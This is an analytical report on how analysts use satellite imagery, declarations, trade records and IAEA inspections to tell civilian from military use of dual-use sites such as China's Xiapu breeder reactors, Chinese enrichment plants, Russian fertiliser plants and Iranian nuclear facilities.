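# Telling civilian from military use of dual-use sites and AI chips by remote evidence

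## What it means to call a site civilian or military

Two CFR-600 reactors stand near Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province in south-eastern China. They are fast breeder reactors, designed to produce more plutonium than they consume, and each is rated at 600 megawatts of electricity. China presents them as civilian power plants, while the US Department of Defense expects that they "will reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium" (quoted in Korda 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*).

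Arms-control specialists call a site dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military purposes, whichever it is serving now. The term covers uranium enrichment plants, fertiliser works, vaccine factories and the data centres that train artificial-intelligence models. Outsiders can seldom inspect these sites in person, so they have to judge from satellite images, official statements, trade records and whatever other evidence they can get. Much of the disagreement over whether a site is civilian or military arises because people are answering different questions.

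Whether a site is civilian or military involves four separate questions, about its function, its capability, its end use and its owner's intention. Function is what the site physically does, such as running a reactor, making ammonia or housing servers. Capability is what it could do with its current equipment, or after a change the owner could make without building a new site. End use is the civilian or military activity that the output serves now, and intention is the end use the owner plans for later.

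The function of the Xiapu site is close to settled. Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, matched the buildings in commercial satellite images to the parts a sodium-cooled breeder needs, and judged from water flowing out to sea that at least one reactor was running. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2026) reports in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* that the second unit likely began trial operation in autumn 2026. Thermal images from October are consistent with that report, but the two units share a cooling-water outlet, so the water's warmth cannot show which of them is running.

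A blanket of uranium surrounds each reactor's core, and neutrons escaping from the core turn part of the uranium into very high-quality plutonium. China has published no figure for the yield, so this capability has to be estimated. *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, by Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, estimates that one reactor at full power could produce 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. The range is based on the design output of a larger French breeder, scaled down, and on another expert's estimate, scaled up from a smaller Japanese breeder.

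End use has to be judged separately for the electricity and the plutonium. The first unit feeds electricity to the grid, which is a civilian use. Plutonium builds up in the blanket regardless of plans for it. It gets an end use only when operators remove the blanket, separate the plutonium at a different plant and send it to a fuel factory or a weapons factory, so even a perfect view of the reactor would not reveal that choice.

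Outsiders must judge China's intentions mostly from promises and labels. China has maintained that the plutonium is only for its peaceful programme, and the terms on which Russia supplies the fuel appear to hold it to that, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russian laws prohibit military use of HEU supplied to China* (2024). Albright and colleagues find the terms less reassuring, because the agreement refers only to the first reactor and Russia would have to notice a breach and then be willing to confront China over it. They also cite a Pentagon report that China had described the CFR-600 as a "national defense investment project" under the rules for military nuclear facilities. According to an industry source cited by Zhang, the second unit would also use Russian fuel, which would bring it under the same ban, though nobody has publicly reported a delivery. China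 may use its own fuel for later reloads, and the ban would then rest on Russian technology alone. The restrictions therefore make military use more awkward for China, but they are weak evidence of what it will do in the 2030s.

### A fertiliser plant, an enrichment plant and a server hall

Nitrogen fertiliser plants make chemicals that explosives factories also need. Ukrainian drones struck one at Dorogobuzh in western Russia on 20 November 2026. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian fertilizer plant that also makes components for explosives* (2026), the plant's owner says it makes about 11% of Russia's ammonium nitrate, and its products can be used in explosives. These facts show that the plant could supply explosives factories, but ammonium nitrate from almost any plant can be used in explosives.

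More evidence exists for Nevinnomyssk Azot, a plant in southern Russia that makes over a million tons of ammonium nitrate a year. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones attack key Russian fertilizer plant linked to explosives production* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials describe it as "a critical component" of Russia's defence industry. Shipping figures support this claim about end use. Between 2022 and 2024, Nevinnomyssk and a sister plant sent at least 38,000 tons of acetic acid and almost 5,000 tons of nitric acid to an explosives factory in Dzerzhinsk, according to Reuters figures in the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Pounds Russian Plant That Feeds Kremlin's Shell Production*. The factory uses such acids to make the explosives in artillery shells. By weight, the deliveries are small compared with the plant's yearly output of ammonium nitrate. Images of its towers and tanks would not have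 established that the plant supplies the shell industry as well as producing fertiliser.

Enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, to a few per cent for most power reactors and far higher for weapons. Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). China publishes no capacity figures, so Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, estimated each plant's capacity from satellite images and Chinese publications. The total comes to about 15.4 million SWU a year by the end of 2026, roughly double the 2020 level, including 5.4 million at a plant called Emeishan. Between 2010 and 2025, China's output and imports exceeded its reactors' needs and its exports by about 41 million SWU. Without Emeishan the surplus would still have been 32 million, so the plant was not needed to meet that demand. Emeishan is also outside civilian regulatory oversight,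 and the expansion kept pace with the growth of China's arsenal. Zhang concludes that Emeishan is the most likely source of any new weapons uranium, but calls the evidence circumstantial because the same plants also serve a fast-growing civilian programme.

His own figures are also consistent with a civilian purpose. China's plants produced 92.4 million SWU over the period against reactor needs of 88.8 million, so most of the surplus comes from the 54 million that China imported. A government that wanted to stop relying on foreign enrichment would have a civilian reason to build a third large plant. Emeishan's regulatory status is harder to explain that way and is the stronger part of his argument.

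Barack Obama drew a similar inference in 2009 about an enrichment plant that Iran had kept secret. He said its "size and configuration" were inconsistent with a peaceful programme, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*. American officials thought the plant was too small to fuel a power reactor, whereas Zhang thinks China's capacity is too large for its reactors. Both arguments infer purpose from a mismatch between capability and civilian need, so they are only as reliable as the estimate of that need.

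A data centre leaves even less physical evidence of its end use than an acid factory, because its output travels by cable rather than in rail wagons or lorries that somebody counts. The same computers can process a bank's payments or sort targets for an air force, and the use can change without anyone moving a machine. Often the owner rents the computers to tenants, who run their own work on them. In the spring of 2026 Iran struck several commercial data centres in the Gulf, including sites of Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the sites supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Some data centres do host civilian and military workloads together, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes, but whether a particular one did so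 on a particular day depends on contracts and software.

### Who asks which question

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, requires it to ensure that what it supervises does not "further any military purposes" (quoted in Jasani, Richter and colleagues, *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*). In practice, its inspectors check something narrower, whether a state has left anything out of its declaration (its formal statement of sites and materials) or diverted anything it declared. The agreement in force in Iran in 2002 covered only diversion, a limit that the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) criticized. Inspectors can make these checks without judging a state's intentions, and a clean result does not show what the state intends.

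What it means to call a site military also depends on the country. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed accept safeguards voluntarily, and China has offered the IAEA its plants at Lanzhou and Hanzhong. If Emeishan is making uranium for warheads, China is not violating any safeguards obligation, but Iran would be if it did the same. Zhang's finding therefore matters for estimates of warhead numbers and has little bearing on the work of IAEA inspectors.

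An export official asks who the end user is because the goods alone don't show whether their use will be civilian or military. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) gives the example of a 3D printer, which can switch from making prosthetic limbs to making fighter-jet parts when someone loads a different file. The official has to decide before the goods leave, so the decision is partly a forecast. Suppliers often attach conditions to cover what they can't foresee, as Russia did with the Xiapu fuel.

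A military commander must decide whether an object is a military objective, which roughly means that it contributes to military action and that its loss would give a definite advantage. The law has no middle category. An object that meets this test loses its protection as a civilian object even if civilians also use it, and an object that no army uses yet can meet the test through its intended use. The term "dual-use" is therefore misleading, according to a Lieber Institute paper. The paper borrows a distinction from space policy, where "dual-use" objects currently serve both civilian and military ends and "dual-purpose" objects have a latent or planned military use. Arms control and export law call both kinds "dual-use", so a lawyer and an arms-control analyst can seem to disagree about a building when they are using the term differently.

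An intelligence analyst who wants to know what an adversary is building, and what it will be able to do in a few years, often needs to assess only capability. The Pentagon's sentence about Xiapu describes a capability, and it would stay true even if all the plutonium went into civilian fuel. People who reply that Russia forbids military use are talking about intention. Both sides can be right, but they can't resolve the dispute until someone notices that they are discussing different things.

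### What the evidence can bear on

No single kind of remote evidence reaches all four questions equally well.

| Evidence | Questions on which it bears |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Function, and whether the site is running; capability, through size and layout; end use only indirectly |
| Declarations | Any of the four, as the state's own account, which someone then has to check |
| Purchase and shipping records | Capability, through the equipment that a site buys; end use, through the customers it supplies |
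| Permits and regulators' reports | Function and planned size; end use, through the authority that oversees the site |
| Scientific, company and government publications | Function and capability; sometimes intention |
| Intercepted or leaked material | End use and intention, though outsiders can rarely check it |

A declaration can mislead even about a site's function. North Korea called a building at its Yongbyon nuclear centre a "radiochemical laboratory". The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, visited in 1992 and reported that the country was building a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. North Korea said it was extracting plutonium for a breeder programme. The visit corrected the label, but testing the claim about purpose required other evidence. Jasani and colleagues, writing in the late 1990s, concluded from this case that satellite observation also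 needs supporting information from many other sources.

A site's absence from permits and regulators' reports can be informative. China's nuclear regulator mentions Lanzhou and Hanzhong in its annual reports but not Emeishan, which hints at a military connection that would not be visible from the buildings.

Intercepted communications and human sources give the most direct evidence of what people plan, but the public usually sees only the conclusions drawn from them. In December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China had likely loaded more than 100 missile silos at three new fields. Korda and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, who monitor those fields in commercial images, had not found enough evidence to corroborate this. Korda says the judgement may rest mainly on human sources or intercepted signals. Readers outside government therefore have little basis for choosing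 between trusting the Pentagon and suspending judgement.

### Sites that are both

Co-location means that civilian and military activities share a site, or lie close enough together for analysts to treat the location as evidence. Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, is the standard cautionary example. Safeguards inspectors had visited it for years before the 1991 Gulf War but had seen only three or four buildings. After the war, they found another area of the site where Iraq had done most of its secret development work. The declared buildings did house declared work, but this was not evidence of what happened elsewhere on the site.

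Proximity to the military can also make a civilian site look military when one organisation routinely does both kinds of work. Peaceful and defence interests have coexisted in China's main nuclear organisations for seventy years, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021). An analyst would therefore expect even a civilian plant to have a military connection on the organisation chart, so finding one is only weak evidence of military use.

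Mixed use is different because one installation serves both civilian and military purposes. At Tuwaitha, an inspector with full access could in principle have separated the civilian buildings from the military ones. That separation isn't possible inside a breeder reactor, which makes electricity and plutonium in the same process, or at Nevinnomyssk, where a civilian and a military customer can draw on the same acid plant. Asking whether such a site is civilian or military forces a choice between two accurate descriptions. The term "military" is also imprecise. Zhang separates China's need for weapons uranium from its other military needs, which he thinks a small pilot plant at Emeishan can meet.

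It is more useful to ask which part of the site is used for military purposes, how much of its output is, and over what period. The share matters less when the military product is potent. Zhang calculates that half of Emeishan's capacity, if used for weapons uranium, would have been enough for an arsenal of about 3,000 warheads, so a plant could do half its work for power stations and still alter the nuclear balance. For data centres, the Lieber Institute proposes separately examining the building and its power supply, the servers, and the data and applications, since one hall may hold a military customer's machines alongside other customers' machines. Where tenants share servers, the split can change from day to day as they start and stop jobs, so a finding about end use needs a date.

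## What satellite images show about a site's function

Satellite images can often show what a site does, and sometimes whether it is operating. How much they show depends first on the sensor, because optical, radar and thermal instruments measure different things.

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. The sharpest commercial ones resolve about 30 centimetres on the ground, according to a table by Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, compares a 35-centimetre pixel to a hubcap. At that scale an analyst can measure a roof, count parked cars and follow construction from week to week, but cannot see beneath a finished roof.

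Glaser and Niemeyer think further improvements in resolution are no longer critical and that more frequent images now add more. Constellations of small satellites already photograph the whole planet daily, and Moric (2022), in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*, lists 300 optical and radar systems that were operating in September 2021. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, gives an example of the benefit. In spring 2014, two companies' satellites photographed North Korea's nuclear test site 59 minutes apart. In the first image, four vehicles, two of them dark, stood near one tunnel entrance. In the second, they had gone, and two dark vehicles stood near another entrance a kilometre away. Pabian read this as a likely official visit to both tunnels, which would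 not have been apparent from the parked vehicles in either image alone.

Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through most cloud. The best commercial ones resolve about 25 centimetres in their most detailed mode. Metal edges return strong echoes, so a fence that barely shows in a photograph can stand out in a radar image. Analysts can also measure ground movements down to millimetres by comparing the echoes from repeated passes. Open Nuclear Network's *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* describes a test of this on a mountain near Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, using two sets of about 200 images each from 2014 to 2022. The ground above the tunnel entrances began to move faster in late 2020, when excavation started. Outside analysts thought the tunnels were for either an enrichment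 plant or a centrifuge factory. The radar data showed when the digging began but not which of the two was being built.

Thermal sensors measure the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which depends on their temperature. Their resolution is still a serious limit. The American satellite Landsat-8 has thermal pixels about 100 metres wide and revisits a site every 16 days, according to Beyond Parallel, a project on Korea at a Washington think tank. A pixel that size averages a hot roof with the cold yard around it. South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A can record a neighbouring infrared band at 5.5 metres, even at night. In 2023 the British company SatVu launched a sharper commercial thermal sensor, HotSat-1, sooner than Glaser and Niemeyer had expected in 2021. It failed after six months, according to Krawec.

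### From coarse images to sharp ones

High-resolution satellites photograph less ground at once than lower-resolution ones. The optical satellite WorldView-3 captures a strip 13 kilometres wide, while a Landsat frame is 185 kilometres across. Analysts' time is an even tighter limit. According to Stanford HAI's seminar announcement *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), high-resolution images cover millions of square kilometres a day, but one person can review only about 100.

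Analysts use a method called tipping and cueing. They monitor a wide area with cheap, low-resolution images, and when something changes (the "tip"), they order or look up a high-resolution image of that spot (the "cue"). Krawec suggests Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites for the first step because their images are free and the satellites return to the same spot every five days.

Pabian reports that a Landsat thermal image from September 2014 showed a warm patch about 60 metres across at one corner of the uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, North Korea. Analysts then examined sharper optical images of that corner and found two banks of three small cooling units, one bank for each of the plant's twin halls. An image from January 2014 also showed white deposits beside both banks, probably cooling vapour that had frozen as it escaped. From this the analysts inferred that both halls might have been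 operating since early that year.

The optical images mattered because a warm patch is weak evidence by itself. Landsat takes its thermal images in daylight, when the sun has heated the ground unevenly. Pabian shows a similar pattern of warmth at a naval base near San Diego, where a walled triangle of sand was the source.

### Reactors, reprocessing plants and centrifuge halls

Reactors are the easiest nuclear facilities to recognise. Glaser and Niemeyer estimate that even a small weapons programme would need a reactor of about 30 megawatts, which could make about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. A reactor of that size is large enough to stand out. It needs a heavy building, a ventilation stack and a way to get rid of its heat. A nuclear power station also has a turbine hall, a switchyard and outgoing power lines. Coal-fired stations have these too, but Pabian points out that they also have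 black coal heaps and long conveyors.

Neither a reactor built only to make plutonium nor a research reactor needs turbines or power lines. Research reactors typically run at 10 to 100 megawatts, which includes the 30 megawatts a weapons programme would need. The absence of power lines therefore rules out a power station but doesn't show whether the reactor is for research or plutonium production.

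Heat is the best sign that a reactor is running. In the summer of 2025, North Korea was refurbishing the façade and roof of its small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that warm water kept flowing into the river throughout the work, so the reactor was probably still running, though the refurbishment might have suggested a shutdown. *Use case*, SatVu's own account of HotSat-1, describes warmth from this reactor, a newer one beside it and a pumping station in late 2023.

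Temperature can also give a rough idea of power. The heat that cooling water removes each second equals the mass of water flowing past in that second times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. A thermal image shows only the surface temperature, so the analyst has to estimate the flow. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) describes such estimates as qualitative, dependent on the weather and possible only for some reactor designs.

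Reprocessing plants are harder to identify. Glaser and Niemeyer warn that a small one could look the same as other industrial plants. Reprocessing does leave a distinctive trace, the radioactive gas krypton-85, which escapes when operators dissolve the spent fuel, but detecting it takes air samples rather than images. A small plant's krypton also has to be distinguishable from what large declared plants have released since the 1950s.

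Heat can still show when a reprocessing plant is working if analysts already know that it is a reprocessing plant. In spring 2016, thermal images showed concentrated heat at Yongbyon's Radiochemical Laboratory that was absent a year earlier. 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) treats this as support for reports of a reprocessing campaign. Beyond Parallel drew a similar conclusion from Landsat images in 2021. Both inferences depend on knowledge gained on the ground, including during Hans Blix's visit in 1992, because the thermal images alone would show only a warm industrial building. Beyond Parallel cautions that heat cannot reveal which process is running inside.

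Centrifuge enrichment plants have the fewest external signatures. A centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas in a fast, narrow cylinder. Thousands fit into an ordinary-looking hall, use little electricity and release almost nothing into the air. Deliveries are also inconspicuous. According to Glaser and Niemeyer, a plant with a capacity of one million separative work units (SWU) a year receives about seven large cylinders of uranium every two weeks and ships out about four smaller ones. They suggest looking instead for the conversion plant that makes the gas, since its emissions are 100 to 1,000 times larger.

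They also write that centrifuge plants need no cooling infrastructure. That is too strong, because the plant at Yongbyon has cooling units. But the units are small, and analysts found them at a plant that Siegfried Hecker, an American scientist, had already visited in 2010. Similar units on an unfamiliar building would suggest air conditioning. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) likewise treats melting snow as a sign that a known enrichment plant is active. Many industries use large, plain halls, and a Syrian cotton-spinning plant was once suspected of being a centrifuge site. Once analysts know a site's function, though, the size of its halls can help them estimate its capacity, as it helped Zhang with China's enrichment plants.

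### Fences, guards and burial

A site has the cooling systems, stacks, power lines and hall spans that its process needs. Owners add fences, guard posts and air defences, or bury a site, because they want to keep people out or fear an attack. These protections are evidence that a site is secret or valuable, and a civilian site can be highly secret and valuable too.

Glaser and Niemeyer observe that nearly every nuclear site has a security perimeter, because its operator has to prevent theft. Krawec expects walls and gated checkpoints at any fast breeder reactor. A fence around a reactor is therefore almost no evidence of whether the reactor is civilian or military. The same is true of guards at a commercial data centre, or air defences near a power station that a government depends on.

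A site near Anarak in central Iran shows how hard it is to tell a site's function from its security features. In 2014 Iranian media reported that the head of the country's atomic energy organisation had visited a nuclear waste store under construction there. Pabian searched free satellite images of the area and found a 75 by 25 metre building inside an exclusion zone, with a separate entrance post and a newly paved road. These features would suit a weapons store just as well. He called the building a "possible" waste store, mainly because of the news report.

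Security features are more useful for deciding where to look than for identifying what a site does. Glaser and Niemeyer think warhead stores may have no distinguishing feature except a security perimeter, so an unguarded building would be a poor candidate, but a guarded one would still be one of thousands of similar sites. Burial should also be interpreted cautiously, because it protects a site from bombs as well as from view, and a government that expects an attack might bury a civilian plant. Deliberate concealment makes detection less likely, so a lack of visible signatures is not good evidence that a site is harmless.

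### The breeder reactors at Xiapu

Krawec's guide, which the Federation of American Scientists published in December 2025, shows how an analyst combines such features at China's two CFR-600 reactors. Her half-metre images show the second unit under construction in December 2022 and the site close to completion in May 2025.

The reactor building should be reinforced concrete, 40 to 50 metres long, windowless and probably domed. In the 2022 image, the curved edge of a shadow reveals the dome. An image from September 2022 is better evidence because builders had not yet covered the reactor, and the outline of its vessel is visible. Analysts value archives partly because images from a few weeks of open construction can reveal more than years of images of the finished roof.

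A tall stack stands beside the building. The guide calls it a ventilation stack, a cooling tower and a smoke stack in different places, which could lead a beginner to expect steam. Krawec warns that the stack is unlikely to give off a visible plume, so the absence of one does not mean that the reactor is idle. The plant releases its waste heat into the sea, and she identifies a discharge channel and a possible intake.

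A large building connected to the reactor by a corridor is probably the turbine hall, which fits a plant that makes electricity. The most specific clue is a row of four slender cylinders with domed metal tops, which Krawec says "could be" argon towers. Argon gas keeps air and moisture away from the sodium, which reacts violently with both. Many kinds of reactor have domes, stacks and turbine halls, but argon towers on this scale would suggest a reactor that uses sodium.

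She also knew from published sources what China was building at Xiapu. The parts she could see matched the ones she expected, which is good evidence that the site is what China says it is. It does not show that an analyst with no background information would have recognised a breeder reactor. Such an analyst might have identified the site only as a coastal nuclear power station.

Krawec took the outflow in the 2025 image as a sign of operation. The image is in natural colour, so it shows the water's movement but not its temperature, and pumps can push water through an idle plant. The warm discharge at Yongbyon is a stronger sign. Krawec's conclusion is still likely to be right, because other sources also report that the first unit was operating.

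None of this helps determine whether the plutonium goes into civilian fuel, as China says, or into warheads, as the Pentagon fears it could. The site needs the same reactor, turbine hall, seawater channels and fence for either use. Workers would also take the blanket out through the same fuel-handling area, and Krawec could say only that this area was probably in one or more of the buildings near the reactor.

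Unusually frequent refuelling of an ordinary power reactor can be a warning sign, because uranium that spends less time in the core yields plutonium better suited to weapons. The uranium blanket around a breeder reactor's core yields such plutonium on a normal schedule, so refuelling frequency doesn't provide the same clue.

### A laser laboratory at Mianyang

Reuters reported in January 2025 that China appeared to be building a very large laser-fusion laboratory at Mianyang, in the south-west. Decker Eveleth of CNA, an American research organisation, had identified it in satellite images. Four long arms, apparently for lasers, surround a central hall for the chamber where the beams would meet. The layout resembles that of the National Ignition Facility in California, but Eveleth estimated that the central hall was about 50% larger.

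In this kind of fusion, lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen isotopes until the atoms fuse. Energy researchers want the reaction to release more energy than it takes to start. Weapons scientists use it to study how matter behaves under conditions like those inside a warhead without a nuclear test. Both groups need long laser halls and a heavily built target chamber, so the unusual shape makes the site's function easy to identify but doesn't reveal its end use. The American laboratory does both kinds of research in the same building.

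Mianyang is also home to China's main nuclear-weapons laboratory, which makes some military use more likely. That inference comes from the site's location and doesn't depend on the building's shape. Civilian and military research would differ in the experiments planned and in who receives the results, and a laboratory can change both without altering the building.

### How reliable is the interpretation?

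Pabian calls image analysis "as much art as science" and wants analysts to attach a level of confidence to each finding, from "suspect" through "possible" to "probable". Those terms mean little unless someone checks how often a "probable" reactor turns out to be a reactor. That requires testing interpreters on sites whose function the organisers know but have not revealed to them.

In a Stanford experiment, analysts and students combined thermal images from HotSat-1 with optical images and other public information to look for signs of nuclear proliferation. According to Stanford HAI, they made several discoveries about analytical method and confirmed that a dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational". The announcement doesn't give the number of sites or images, or an error rate. "Confirmed" is a strong word, since no inspector could enter the reactor building. The thermal images,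 optical images and open sources were consistent, which is encouraging, but the analysts could still have been wrong about what was happening inside.

Tests of automated image analysis have so far addressed the simpler task of locating structures. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, trained a neural network to pick out buildings and other structures in images of nuclear complexes. It found most of the structures of interest, with some false positives. This could save analysts a lot of tracing, but the network did not have to decide whether a building was a reactor or a warehouse. According to Stanford HAI's announcement, no automatic method can yet determine whether a site is making weapons.

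Puccioni's *Detection via Persistence* describes a project in which Sandia National Laboratories and the satellite company BlackSky took frequent images of surrogate sites, which stand in for the real targets. A design like this could produce proper error rates, because the organisers can find out what happens at a surrogate site. The sample would also need to include ordinary factories, because an interpreter who sees only nuclear sites cannot raise a false alarm. False alarms are the main risk with a plant that looks as plain as a centrifuge hall.

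For now, readers mostly have to judge an interpretation by the interpreter's training and reasoning, which vary widely. In *Raising standards*, Puccioni and Ashdown describe growing concern among practitioners that open-source image analysts have no common professional standards. They suggest professional bodies that could review and accredit the work. Accreditation would help weed out careless analysts, but without blind tests even careful analysts can't say how often the interpretations they called "probable" have been correct.

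## What declarations and inspections add

With the state's consent, inspectors can test an image analyst's reading of a building by going inside. Much of their work is comparing a site with the state's own declaration about it. A declaration is useful even to people who distrust it, because it commits the state to particular buildings, quantities and uses that inspectors can check.

### From declaration to access

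Every state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then sends the Agency the design of each nuclear facility and regular accounts of its nuclear material. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report on the country, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. A state with an Additional Protocol also declares its uranium mines, the workshops that make centrifuge parts, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site.

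The date of a declaration matters too. Under the original rule, a state could wait to submit design information until 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material. A later rule, modified Code 3.1, requires this information as soon as the state decides to build. Inspectors can then visit while the walls are open and compare the finished plant with what they saw. Iran stopped applying this rule in February 2021, and the IAEA has received no early design information for the new reactors Iran has announced.

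Analysts in Vienna compare the declaration with the findings of earlier inspections and with everything else they can collect, including scientific papers, trade databases, news reports and satellite images. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Agency acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017. Analysts compare images of a site from two dates and check whether the declaration accounts for any changes. A new annex at a uranium plant is unremarkable if it appears in the state's latest design information, but otherwise the analysts have reason to ask about it.

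Governments also pass intelligence to the IAEA, and several investigations of undeclared activity began that way. Parada and colleagues write that the agency checks this intelligence before using it, with tools ranging from its own safeguards data to "google searches and common sense", a phrase they take from Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the agency. They also warn that a state could use AI to forge satellite images that incriminate a rival.

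Inspectors normally ask a state about an inconsistency before they inspect, since the state may have an innocent explanation. In 2018 and 2019 the IAEA's evaluation of its information on Iran raised several questions about possible undeclared nuclear material, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran refused access to two sites for months, then agreed in August 2020. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, recorded that inspectors took samples at the first site soon afterwards and planned to visit the second within weeks. The IAEA later reported uranium particles from both. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* explains that in May 2025 the IAEA connected some of the undeclared sites it had investigated to weapons-relevant work before 2003.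 The IAEA reached that finding about six years after its first questions, and the activities concerned were more than twenty years old.

Those visits were complementary access, the Additional Protocol's term for visits beyond routine inspections. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. A state may ask for managed access, which lets it protect commercial secrets, physical security or information useful to bomb-makers. The state might cover a control panel, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Under the protocol, these arrangements must still let the Agency answer the question that prompted the visit.

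Environmental sampling can reveal what passed through a room years earlier. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the dust for microscopic particles and measure their isotopes. A particle of highly enriched uranium shows that the material, or something contaminated with it, was once there. In 2003 inspectors found such particles at Natanz, where Iran said it had made only low-enriched uranium. Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The IAEA obtained comparable parts from Pakistan, and in 2005 it judged that the results, on balance, supported a foreign origin for most of the contamination. Those particles were evidence of a smuggling network, but not that Iran had enriched uranium to that level.

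If a state's answers and routine inspections leave too little information, the IAEA can request a special inspection, which may extend to places the state never declared. Its best-known request was to North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium accumulates americium after separation, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when it was separated. The inspectors' samples indicated several operations in different years. Neither the declared quantity nor the declared history could be right. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked to inspect two undeclared sites that might hold waste from those operations. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could not force its way in to find out how much plutonium there was.

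### What the Agency's conclusions cover

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion for every state with safeguards in force. Its scope depends on the agreement.

| Agreement | What the IAEA can conclude for the year | What the conclusion omits |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | The state's later plans, and military work that involves no nuclear material |
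| Comprehensive agreement alone | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Also anything that the state did not declare |
| Voluntary agreement with a nuclear-armed state | Safeguarded material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it under the agreement's terms | Also every site that the state did not offer or the IAEA did not select |

The first conclusion is the strongest, and the IAEA reaches it only after finding no indication that the state diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. Its value therefore depends on how thoroughly the Agency could look. A state that signed the protocol last year may wait several years for this conclusion while analysts check that its declarations are complete.

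The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear explosives but allows some other military uses of uranium, so a state can arrange to take uranium out of ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine. Brazil and Australia have both opened talks with the IAEA about how this would work.

A government that privately planned to leave the treaty in five years could accumulate enriched uranium under full safeguards, and the IAEA could correctly report that all its material remained in peaceful activities. Under the Additional Protocol, a state declares its general plans for its fuel cycle over the next ten years, but inspectors can compare these plans only with what it later builds.

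The Agency can also report that it is unable to reach a conclusion, which has been its position on Iran since early 2026.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month. They began returning in August and by February 2026 had visited every undamaged facility except a power station in early construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran did not let them into any of the damaged facilities. The United States and Israel attacked again the day after the report's date, and inspections stopped.

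Since then, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June, September and October. Iran turned down every other visit the Agency proposed in the latest reporting period, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of the Agency's report of 13 November.

The biggest loss is the record of how much enriched uranium Iran has and where it is. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of the 60% material, but they now cannot give the stock's size, composition or whereabouts. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month.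 Iran's 60% stock contained about ten times that much, and by November 2026 the IAEA's check of that stock was well over a year late.

In early 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The IAEA told Iran what it had seen and asked to verify the contents. The vehicles could have been moving uranium, but they could also have been carrying guards or repair crews. The IAEA also saw activity at the damaged enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and wrote that without access it could not confirm the "nature and purpose" of the work. Iran might have been clearing rubble, making the sites safe, recovering equipment or preparing to enrich again, and the early stages of these jobs can look much the same from above.

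Images were better at confirming damage. In March 2026 they showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, but not the condition of the underground halls. Iran reported an attack on its heavy-water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and two days later the IAEA observed severe damage there. The IAEA also identified a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor after Iran reported attacks on that site. In each case Iran's account named a place where analysts could look for damage.

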